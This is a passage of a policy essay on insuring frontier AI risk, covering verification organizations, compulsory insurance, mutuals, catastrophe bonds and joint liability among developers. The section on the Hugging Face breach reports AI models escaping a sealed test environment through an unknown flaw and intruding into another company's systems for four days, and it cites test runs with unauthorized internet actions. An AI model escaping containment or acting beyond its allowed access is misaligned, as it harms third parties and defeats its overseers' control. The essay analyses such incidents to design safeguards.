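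Several parts of the bill would make leniency riskier. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, presumably by a different IVO. Because the Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time as the developer, a developer that dismissed its IVO after a bad report would attract attention. Reporting problems could also help an IVO keep its license later, if it had identified a weakness and recommended an adequate fix. But an IVO might fill its reports with minor warnings to protect itself.

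These measures would work best on questions with verifiable answers, such as whether an outsider could reach a model's weights. They would be a much weaker check on a judgment that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could make optimistic assumptions to please a client, and the regulator might struggle to prove them unreasonable.

The FDA's experience suggests a better arrangement. Drug companies also pay for reviews of their products, but they can't switch reviewers if they dislike the result. Congress could let the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer, charge the developer a set fee, and rotate the IVOs every few years. The developer would still pay, but it could not reward a lenient IVO with more business. An assigned IVO might still be lenient with a company that could later hire its staff, so the arrangement would also need rules on hiring.

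Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the product-testing company whose safety mark appears on billions of goods. Manufacturers pay UL for its tests, yet people trust the results. Weil notes that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when dangerous electrical equipment burned down buildings. Manufacturers have since taken over paying, but he thinks the system still works because buyers are usually the ones who could be hurt, so they look for a reliable mark. An AI developer's customers have less reason to demand a strict assessment when the likely victims are strangers. Weil would therefore have liability insurers do the assessments, since they would have to pay claims if they underestimated the risk.

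## A compulsory insurance requirement for AI developers

Weil proposes that liability insurers replace independent verification organizations (IVOs) as the judges of frontier AI safety. To do this, insurers would have to sell far more AI cover than they do today, although many are currently trying to sell less.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Most American business insurance policies don't mention AI, so insurers and policyholders generally assume that the policies cover its ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot misleading a customer. But more than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI claims, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper sponsored by the IVO advocate Fathom. State regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests by April 2026.

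The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest exclusions, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The word "alleged" would let Berkley refuse to pay whenever a plaintiff blamed AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Some insurers may never use their exclusions. AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to do so.

Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Trout reports that existing policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. These policies probably would not cover an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

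A few specialists sell AI cover in small amounts. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if an AI model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own money.

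CSIS gives two main reasons for the shortage. Insurers can't see how their customers use AI, and a flaw in one popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. The losses so far are also hard to average because they range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's settlement.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the alarm is exaggerated and expect a dedicated market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. They may be right about everyday claims, but a $50 million policy would cover only 1/2,000 of the losses from the $100 billion accident in the earlier examples.

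### Share value and the ability to pay

A developer worth more than $1 trillion may not be able to pay for a very large accident, because its cash and short-term investments can be a small fraction of its value. Anthropic is an example. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, a step toward selling shares to the public. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, or $131.7 billion in total. People familiar with the sale expected investors to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, more than ten times that total.

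That valuation reflects profits investors expect in the future. A court can't collect it, and a disaster could destroy much of it, because customers might leave and the government might suspend the developer's license. The developer could sell new shares to pay its victims, but investors would buy them only if the surviving business was worth more than the remaining damages. Ignoring its other debts, a developer can therefore pay for a disaster only if

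damages ≤ money on hand + value of the business after the disaster

A developer with $132 billion on hand and a business worth $1.5 trillion could pay for a $100 billion accident immediately. It would have to raise another $368 billion to cover a $500 billion disaster. If the business was then worth only $200 billion, investors would supply no more than that, and at least $168 billion of the victims' losses would go uncompensated.

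Suppliers would also want to be paid. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms extending into 2029. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

The SpaceXAI payments alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month. A developer with $32 billion left after an accident could make payments of that size for about ten months without new revenue. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever remained, though the suppliers could recover part of their losses by renting the computers to someone else.

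Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Day-to-day losses are a smaller threat to the company's cash. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026.

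In 2025, Trout considered which developers could pay a $20 billion liability, about the most he thinks one company could insure. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could and that most startups could not, but he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic could now pay that sum six times over, so regulators would need to recheck licensed developers' finances often.

Small developers are therefore still judgment-proof against a large accident, while the richest become judgment-proof only when damages reach the hundreds of billions. Insurers cannot cover losses that large, so if compulsory insurance is to make the richest developers safer, it has to do so mainly by some means other than increasing the money available to pay damages.

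### When insurance makes a company safer

In his test, Trout first asks what makes an industry careless when it has no insurance, since this determines how much more careful insurers could make it. He then asks whether insurers are likely to prevent more harm than their cover encourages.

For frontier AI, Trout finds several causes of carelessness besides limited assets. Developers are racing for market share. A company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals, and one that causes a disaster damages the whole industry's reputation. Founders may also be overconfident. He thinks these problems matter more for the richest developers than being judgment-proof does.

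On the second step, he expects insurers to work hardest when they cover a few large customers. People in the industry told him that insurers give much more attention to policies above about $100 million. Specialized insurers tend to understand their customers' risks better, and mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, have a good record of preventing losses.

Trout also favors a single insurer for the whole frontier industry, because no rival could then profit from that insurer's safety work. He cites studies in which monopoly insurers spent more on prevention.

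Under a negligence rule, however, a single insurer could reduce its claims by keeping industry standards low, because courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. Under strict liability, the insurer pays whether or not the developer met the standard, so it gains more from research that raises safety. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

The second step matters most for a rich developer. A company with $132 billion would pay for a $2 billion accident in full. If it buys a $2 billion policy, it no longer bears that loss, so the policy makes it less careful unless the insurer's inspections and conditions offset the lost incentive. The same policy creates less moral hazard for a small developer, which could not have paid $2 billion anyway.

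### A weak mandate and a strong one

Trout uses two imaginary laws to show how much the details matter.

| Feature | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
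| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers must cover listed dangers, such as biological weapons and infrastructure failures |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including one owned by the developer | Only highly rated insurers, and none that a developer owns just to insure itself |

Under the weak mandate, he expects several insurers to compete for business, charge too little and learn about the risk only as claims come in. They would exclude catastrophes, where he thinks insurance could help most. Each policy would be too small to justify much inspection.

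The strong mandate would give an insurer reason to study each developer closely, but insurers might not offer the cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a policy with a limit of a few hundred million dollars would cost about 6% to 10% of that limit, compared with the 0.05% to 0.5% typical for cyber insurance. He expects that insurers would not sell policies with limits much above $500 million.

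If the same rate applied to a $2 billion policy, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year. At Anthropic's rate of revenue for the first half of 2026, $200 million would be about 0.6% of its annual sales. A startup with $100 million in annual revenue could not pay that premium. Trout would either exempt smaller developers or reduce their required cover in line with their activity.

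Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a mandate. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with two of AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, also argues for AI insurance. He says that AIUC did not pay for his 2025 research. Readers can check his reasoning, but not the private conversations behind his prices.

Insurance probably won't work unless the law makes developers pay for harm, according to comments in Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). If a developer owed nothing when criminals misused its model, for example, a liability insurer would have no reason to charge more for weak protection against misuse. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, observe that California's SB 53 focuses on disclosure, whereas the vetoed SB 1047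 focused on liability.

Contracts already limit much of what developers owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A company that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million because of a faulty answer could generally recover no more than $1 million. Compulsory insurance would therefore mostly protect people who had no contract with the developer.

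The law would also have to specify what counts toward the limit. The memo *LawAI Research Notes I* points out that some policies pay legal defense costs from the same sum as damages. If defending a case cost $300 million, a $2 billion policy of this kind would leave $1.7 billion for victims. The memo also warns that a developer might advertise its policy as proof of safety, even if the insurer had checked very little.

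### Mutuals, compulsory pools and captives

To get past the $500 million barrier, Trout would encourage frontier developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could threaten to make insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share a risk they would rather avoid. Either arrangement would probably become the only supplier of this cover.

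A mutual should cost less because it returns any surplus to its members. Developers could also lend it engineers who understand the technology. Trout expects the compulsory pool to charge more and be less effective at preventing harm, which would give developers a reason to organize the mutual themselves.

The mutual would still need capital. Five developers each paying $200 million a year would give it $1 billion annually, so one full $2 billion claim would use up two years of premiums. Members would have to contribute more money at the start, or the mutual would have to buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Reinsurers may be just as reluctant to take this risk.

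Shared ownership would give each developer a reason to watch the others, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But inspectors lent by one developer might learn a competitor's trade secrets or demand safeguards that would slow that competitor down. Nuclear utilities had less of this problem because they mostly served separate territories. Members of an AI mutual might also agree to inspect one another leniently. The mutual would need its own permanent inspectors and strict rules on confidentiality.

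A developer may prefer a captive insurer, an insurance company that it owns. A pure captive insures only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored the idea. Trout would not let a pure captive satisfy the mandate, because it would share its parent's overconfidence and have little reason to challenge the parent's plans. He also fears that if the largest developers insured themselves, smaller ones would be left without an insurance market.

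A captive with enough money set aside could still compensate victims, much as a deposit would. The parent would also still have reason to be careful, because its own money would pay the claims. But with a captive, no outsider can refuse the developer cover. A law could let captives pay the first part of each loss and require an independent insurer to cover losses above that.

### Insurers as verifiers

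Weil expects an insurer to keep monitoring a developer after selling it a policy, because the insurer's money remains at risk until the policy ends. The insurer could also require the developer to make repairs as a condition of continued cover.

The insurer could hire the same experts an IVO would, or pay an independent firm to evaluate the developer. Similarly, car insurers pay for many pedestrian injuries, so they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

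Under Weil's proposal, each policy would cover a developer and all its models for a year. Ordinary updates would not need new cover, but the insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, the publication of a model's weights, or the appearance of unevaluated abilities. Workers' compensation insurers charge a premium based on expected payroll, then adjust it at the end of the year to match actual payroll. An AI insurer could do the same with computing power or the number of users.

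A one-year policy may not cover harm that appears after it expires. For example, thieves might steal a model this year and use it in an attack three years from now. Trout explains that an occurrence policy covers incidents during its term whenever the claim is made, while a claims-made policy covers only claims made before it expires. An occurrence policy would protect victims better if the developer changed insurers or closed, but it would leave insurers exposed to claims for years and probably cost more.

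The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. Weil thinks officials could do both without judging which models are safe, but that seems too optimistic. To choose between $2 billion and $20 billion of cover, they would need some estimate of the harm a model could cause. They would also need to know whether an insurer's own estimate of that harm was reasonable before deciding whether it had enough capital.

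Weil accepts that insurers would have little reason to assess the risk of the most extreme disasters well, since the losses would exceed what they could pay. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and have the government monitor the largest risks. He suggests adding the insurance mandate to the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight.

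### A premium without a loss history

Insurers usually base prices on past claims, but Weil notes that they covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses. For AI, they could use a developer's computing power, test results and number of users, and charge more when there is little evidence. The invented example below shows how this might work for a policy that pays up to $2 billion after the developer has paid the first $100 million.

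| Event | Chance per year | Damages | Insurer pays | Average yearly cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes a test and disrupts other companies | 5% | $300 million | $200 million | $10 million |
| Criminals use a stolen model in cyberattacks | 1% | $3 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| A model helps cause a catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 million |

The insurer expects to pay an average of $32 million a year in claims. It might add $18 million for inspections and other expenses. It also needs capital in case it has to pay the full $2 billion. It might reserve $1 billion for this policy and rely on its other business for the rest. If its investors want an extra 8% a year for the risk, that adds $80 million. The premium would then be $130 million, more than half of it for capital. That is 6.5% of the limit, which is within Trout's range.

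Suppose the insurer can't tell whether the chance of attacks with a stolen model is 1% or 3%. If it assumes 3%, the premium rises by $40 million, the kind of surcharge Weil calls "a tax on opacity." The developer could avoid it by letting the insurer's engineers inspect its security and showing that the lower figure is right.

The premium depends much less on the risk of the worst outcome. If the developer halved the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe, society would save an average of $50 million a year, but the insurer would save only $1 million. The catastrophe accounts for more than two-thirds of the expected damage but only about 6% of the expected claims.

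Weil answers that many precautions, such as better security against theft and stronger containment during tests, would reduce both ordinary claims and catastrophes. This is persuasive for precautions against models escaping or being stolen. It is less persuasive for a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone design a biological weapon, because such a safeguard might prevent few ordinary claims.

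Insurers can also price only the dangers they have thought of. Trout notes that life insurers, which already modeled epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. He suggests requiring AI insurers to search regularly for new threats, perhaps with the government's help.

### The record of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would use anything like the detailed estimates above. They expect premiums to depend mostly on a developer's size and industry, as cyber insurance premiums do, so a developer that spent heavily on safety would pay about the same as one of similar size that didn't.

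In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to learn which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to make computer systems more secure.

Poor data was one cause, because companies hid many attacks and criminals changed their methods as defenses improved. Insurers sometimes avoided collecting detailed reports, because people suing their customers might obtain them. A surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020 and led to large premium increases.

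Insurers also struggled to check what customers told them. Most relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. Because insurers learned little from such answers, most set prices by revenue and industry.

The possibility of simultaneous losses also made insurers cautious. Thousands of companies use the same operating systems and cloud services, so one flaw could affect much of an insurer's business. Many insurers responded by excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure from coverage. CSIS also cites Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism that insurers may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing customers who paid the criminals.

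AI has most of the same problems. Companies report few of their AI failures, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about how to make models safe. Accidental AI failures might be easier to predict than deliberate attacks, but Schwarcz and Wolff think past data would become outdated too fast. They conclude that only rules imposed beforehand, such as compulsory tests, audits and incident reports, are likely to change developers' behavior much.

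Trout replies that cyber insurers have generally priced their total risk well. In 2017, when two major attacks caused more than $3 billion in insured losses, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums across the industry. He blames the later surge in claims on the pandemic, which pushed employees into poorly secured remote work. That can't be the whole explanation if the surge began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff report. Profits also show only that insurers collected enough money overall, and Trout accepts that they are weak evidence that each customer's premium matched its risk.

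He argues more convincingly that a crude premium can still do some good. A premium that rises with the scale of a developer's operations makes rapid expansion more expensive, even if it doesn't reflect the quality of the developer's safeguards. Insurers can also require particular safeguards without pricing them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

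The strong mandate would also create a very different market from cyber insurance, where insurers have many customers, each too small to justify an expensive inspection. An insurer with five AI developers as customers and $2 billion at stake on each could afford a permanent team of experts at every one. This answers the objection about questionnaires better than the one about knowledge, because the experts could find an unprotected account, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure whether a model would behave dangerously in a situation its developer has never tested.

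CSIS argues instead that cyber insurance failed as a regulator because nobody first built shared incident records and reliable ways to verify security. It proposes a national database of AI incidents and licensed IVOs. These proposals suit its sponsor's interests, but the database has wider support, including from Schwarcz and Wolff. Lawmakers could require incident reports and audits first, then raise the amount of compulsory insurance as insurers learn to use the results.

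### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safety restrictions switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for information to help with the test. They moved through its systems for most of four days. According to CSIS, they did not touch customer data.

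The hypothetical policy would probably have paid nothing. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair the damage, but OpenAI would have paid the whole claim itself unless it legally owed Hugging Face more than $100 million. Hugging Face also asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. A liability policy covers compensation that the law requires, so it might not pay for such a voluntary contribution.

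If the models had destroyed customers' data and caused $3 billion in damages, the policy could have paid its full $2 billion. But Hugging Face would first have had to show that OpenAI was legally responsible, and the two companies had no contract that settled who was liable. Under Trout's narrow mandate, the event would also have had to be one of the catastrophes named in the law.

Ordinary cyber policies might not have filled the gap. After the breach, a review with input from about 700 security executives advised companies to check how their policies define a "user." If a policy counts only employees and contractors as users, it may not cover the actions of an AI agent.

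Before the test, an insurer could have asked OpenAI to do several things:

- hire outside hackers to attack the containment system;
- run the models on computers with no physical route to the internet;
- install alarms that would stop the test if a model made an unexpected connection;
- give notice whenever it planned to switch off safety restrictions.

A questionnaire would probably have missed the problem, because OpenAI could honestly have answered that the environment was sealed. Expert inspectors might also have missed a flaw that nobody knew about, but they could have insisted on a second barrier, so that one flaw would not allow an escape, and on monitoring that could detect an escape within minutes.

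The breach would affect the next premium more than it would affect any claim. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8%. An insurer could use this figure to justify higher premiums or stricter containment before a large loss occurred. It couldn't treat the figure as the yearly chance of an accident, because it is a share of test runs and most such actions cause little damage.

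The insurer would need to learn about these near misses, but a developer would have a reason to hide them. Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that the developer risked. This would make near misses more expensive, but also more tempting to hide. A license could require developers to report them to the insurer and the regulator at the same time, and the insurer could suspend cover for similar tests until the developer had repaired its containment. Because the license would depend on having cover, the developer would then have to stop those tests.

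## Joint liability, catastrophe bonds and public backstops for the largest losses

A $2 billion insurance policy would cover only 2% of a $100 billion AI accident, and insurers may not offer even that much. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes a bounded maximum loss among its six tests for insurability, and nobody can confidently estimate that maximum for frontier AI. Several proposals would therefore raise the rest of the money from the developer's rivals, from bond investors or from the government.

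### Making rivals pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should owe the remainder. He models this on state insurance guaranty associations, which collect money from other insurers to pay a failed insurer's customers.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests a formula based on the developer's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, sets each bank's payments with a similar kind of formula.

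Suppose a developer with only $30 billion causes $100 billion of damage. It pays the full $30 billion, and its four rivals owe the other $70 billion. The risk scores below are invented. The last column shows what each company would owe if developer A had halved its score before the accident.

| Developer | Risk score | Payment | Payment if A had halved its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer | Not used | $30 billion | $30 billion |
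| A | 40 | $28 billion | $17.5 billion |
| B | 30 | $21 billion | $26.25 billion |
| C | 20 | $14 billion | $17.5 billion |
| D | 10 | $7 billion | $8.75 billion |

Nuclear plant owners already share losses through the retrospective premium, but they pay equal amounts per reactor.

Suppose this accident had a 1% chance of happening, and the responsible developer could have halved that chance by spending $300 million. The precaution would have reduced the developer's own expected loss by only $150 million, so the developer had no financial reason to take it. But it would also have reduced its rivals' expected losses by $350 million. The industry would have gained $500 million for $300 million, so the rivals had good reason to press the developer to act, or to help pay.

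Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits. They would also have more reason to share tools for detecting dangerous behavior, because a safer rival would reduce their own exposure. They might form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members that adopt more safeguards.

This cooperation wouldn't be automatic. Developer A would save the most of any rival, but its $140 million saving is less than the $150 million needed to make the precaution worthwhile for the responsible developer. So at least two rivals would have to contribute, and each would prefer that the others paid. They would also need to know about the danger, which a competitor may be hiding. A license could help by giving a mutual's inspectors the right to examine every member.

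Friedman points out that joint liability also has little effect unless courts first hold the responsible developer liable. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, is a model state bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. Her *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would let victims hold companies along the AI supply chain jointly liable. Those companies helped make or supply the product, whereas the rival developers Friedman discusses may have had no connection with it.

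### Careful firms, cartels and companies that leave

Developer D has the lowest risk score, but it still owes $7 billion for an accident it did nothing to cause. Friedman answers that companies can lower their bills by becoming safer. Developer A in the table, for example, would have saved $10.5 billion by halving its score. But the inputs he suggests mostly measure a company's size. If a developer spent $300 million on better containment, its computing power, parameters and revenue would stay the same, and so would its score. The formula would have to include inspection results to reward that kind of care.

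Joint liability could also make the responsible developer less careful if its rivals had to pay too early. Friedman's simplest solution is to make that developer pay out everything it has before its rivals owe anything. But he worries that this could bankrupt a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or let a less careful owner acquire its staff and technology. He also considers making rivals pay sooner, once the company's payments reach a fixed sum or a percentage of what it can pay, or when an official decides.

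An earlier trigger would weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions. If rivals took over payment after the first $10 billion, the $300 million precaution would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $50 million. Friedman would limit this problem by treating the rivals' payments as loans and by denying the developer government grants and some legal protections. A loan preserves the incentive only to the extent that the developer can repay it.

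The rivals might not have the money either. After an AI catastrophe, customers and investors could abandon the whole industry, so A might have to raise $28 billion just as its own business collapsed. If A failed too, B, C and D would owe more. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so few would be left to share the losses if several failed.

Cooperation on safety might also turn into collusion. In antitrust review, courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive this review, but he would consider an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Yun (2026), in *Examining the Growing Movement to Grant Antitrust Exemptions for Coordinated Behavior*, describes similar exemptions sought for environmental and journalistic aims, and their tension with the traditional rule against collusion.

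David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, has attacked the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports his reply to calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier development. He told the companies to slow down on their own and stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel." He added that they already risk large product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack.

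Sacks's advice doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma that Friedman describes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. Every developer might prefer that all of them took more care, but one that slows down alone loses ground. An agreement to delay risky models would also reduce competition, so there is a real danger of a cartel. Congress could exempt shared incident reports, security methods and audits from antitrust law, but require a regulator to approve any agreement that affects launches. Agreements on prices would remain illegal.

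Finally, some companies might leave the scheme. If A left by moving abroad before the accident, B's bill would rise from $21 billion to $35 billion. The richest companies would have the strongest reason to leave, or to put their AI work in a subsidiary with few assets. Lawmakers could make membership a condition of selling AI services in the country, require guarantees from parent companies, and hold members responsible for accidents that happened before they left. A company could still leave by giving up the market altogether.

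### Bonds that pay after a disaster

Catastrophe bonds raise money in advance to cover damage from a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue them through special purpose vehicles. These are separate legal entities that hold the investors' money in safe assets, so it is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. The developer pays the investors each year for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back.

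The proposal would let regulators require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a license. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a "Catastrophic Risk Index," which would draw on independent assessments of the developer's safety practices.

AI risk bonds, a related design, focus on failures of current models, such as exploiting a loophole in their instructions or persistently giving false answers. Each developer issues a bond and chooses the event that would trigger payment. An escrow account holds the money, and independent auditors rate the risk.

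The interest on an AI risk bond is meant to show how dangerous investors think the developer's system is. In the economic model behind the design, investors buy until the bond is as attractive as a safe investment:

(1 − p) · u(R) = u(r)

Here p is the chance that the bond pays out to victims and investors lose everything, R is what investors receive per dollar otherwise, r is what a safe investment returns per dollar, and u measures how much investors value the money. If p is 2%, a safe investment returns $1.04 per dollar and investors care only about average gains, R must be about $1.061. Investors who dislike risk will want more. In the model, a developer can lower its interest payments by making harm less likely, and usually also by making its system's effects easier to predict.

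Investors may also reward a developer for choosing a weak trigger, rather than punish it as the design assumes. If the trigger is so narrow that it almost never applies, investors will nearly always keep their money, which is bad for victims. If a license required the bond, the regulator would therefore have to set or at least approve the trigger.

### The price of a $500 million bond

Suppose a developer issues a $500 million bond with a 2% chance each year of triggering a full payout. The developer pays investors 6% a year on top of the interest their money earns in safe assets. This risk spread costs $30 million a year, three times the average annual loss of $10 million. The table shows how the cost would change if investors revised their estimate of the risk but still demanded three times the average loss.

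| Chance of a payout each year | Average yearly loss | Risk spread | Developer's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | 3% | $15 million |
| 2% | $10 million | 6% | $30 million |
| 4% | $20 million | 12% | $60 million |

AI Frontiers expects a higher price because the risk is new and hard to model. It estimates that a developer would pay 10% to 14% a year, or $50 million to $70 million in this example, for a bond with a 2% average loss.

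At the lower price, a precaution that halved the chance of a payout would save the developer $15 million a year, so a $300 million precaution would take 20 years to recover its cost. The bond might be more useful as a warning. A jump in the spread from 6% to 12% could prompt the regulator to inspect the developer, though the spread could also rise because investors had become warier of risky investments in general.

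The choice of trigger affects how quickly and fairly the bond pays. A trigger based on court-awarded damages is accurate, but victims might wait years. A parametric trigger, which depends on something measurable, is faster but may miss harm the bond is meant to cover. The World Bank's pandemic bonds used an outbreak's size, growth and geographic spread as triggers. Under such a rule, an outbreak could kill many people in one country without spreading far enough to release the money.

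A parametric trigger for an AI catastrophe bond might count the outside computers a model had entered without permission. The bond could then pay out $500 million after a harmless escape, but nothing after a single break-in that shut down a power grid. If the trigger were the grid's failure instead, someone would have to determine whether AI had caused it, and investors with $500 million at stake would have a strong incentive to dispute the finding.

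AI Frontiers also considers a trigger based on total AI losses across the industry. This would avoid disputes over which developer was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful. The essay suggests combining methods, such as setting the money aside after a specified technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability. Victims would still have to wait for the court, but investors could not withdraw the money in the meantime.

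Few investors could judge an AI model themselves, so they would depend on auditors' ratings. If developers chose and paid the auditors, the auditors would have the same conflict of interest that Weil sees in independent verification organizations. Proponents of AI risk bonds suggest that a neutral body could assign and rotate the auditors.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that bond prices would reveal much about the risk. Developers know far more than investors, and someone would still have to assess the risk in detail before selling the bond. The report's contributors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trout's employer could compete with the bonds. The argument is still sound, because investors can't price in information that developers withhold.

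The bonds would also lack one of the usual attractions of catastrophe bonds, which is that disasters such as a Florida hurricane seldom affect the whole stock market. An AI disaster would probably cause AI companies' shares to fall, and Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched. Investors could therefore lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but they would want compensation for the cost of those bets.

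AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying $10 million a year each could at first support $350 million to $500 million of cover in total, and that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 5% of the losses from a $100 billion accident. Catastrophe bonds now provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues, partly because investors must put up the full sum in advance.

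AI Frontiers argues that a lack of buyers for the bonds at a plausible price would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors couldn't understand the bonds.

### What the terrorism backstop costs its users

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) explains that construction projects stopped because lenders required terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues put the attacks' total economic cost at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. They fear that an AI disaster could have a similar effect if insurers withdrew and businesses then stopped using AI.

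Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, who can decline it (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). After an attack, the Treasury would pay part of the insurers' losses. *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Mike Flood, 2026) says the program has never had to pay a claim.

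The promise may have been valuable anyway. Senator Katie Britt said in *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Dave McCormick, Colleagues Introduce Legislation* that terrorism cover effectively became unavailable when the program lapsed briefly in 2014. She was promoting a renewal, but her account fits what happened after 2001. The program expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034, according to APPA, a public power association. Supporters had hoped the Senate's defense bill would include the extension, but the insurance trade group NAMIC reported in late July that it did not.

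The government charges insurers no upfront premium for this protection, although it could recover some of its spending later through surcharges on commercial policies. Trout and colleagues call the program a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An insurer that gets free protection against the largest losses has less reason to charge more for a vulnerable building. Free protection would likewise give AI insurers less reason to prevent catastrophes.

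The existing program would cover few AI accidents because it applies only to events that officials certify as terrorism. A model's escape during a test, for example, would not qualify. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, questions whether the certification rules, which Congress wrote with physical attacks in mind, would work even for a catastrophic cyberattack by terrorists. Investigators may take months to find out who carried out such an attack. Coverage under an AI backstop could instead depend on the size of the loss and the model's role in it.

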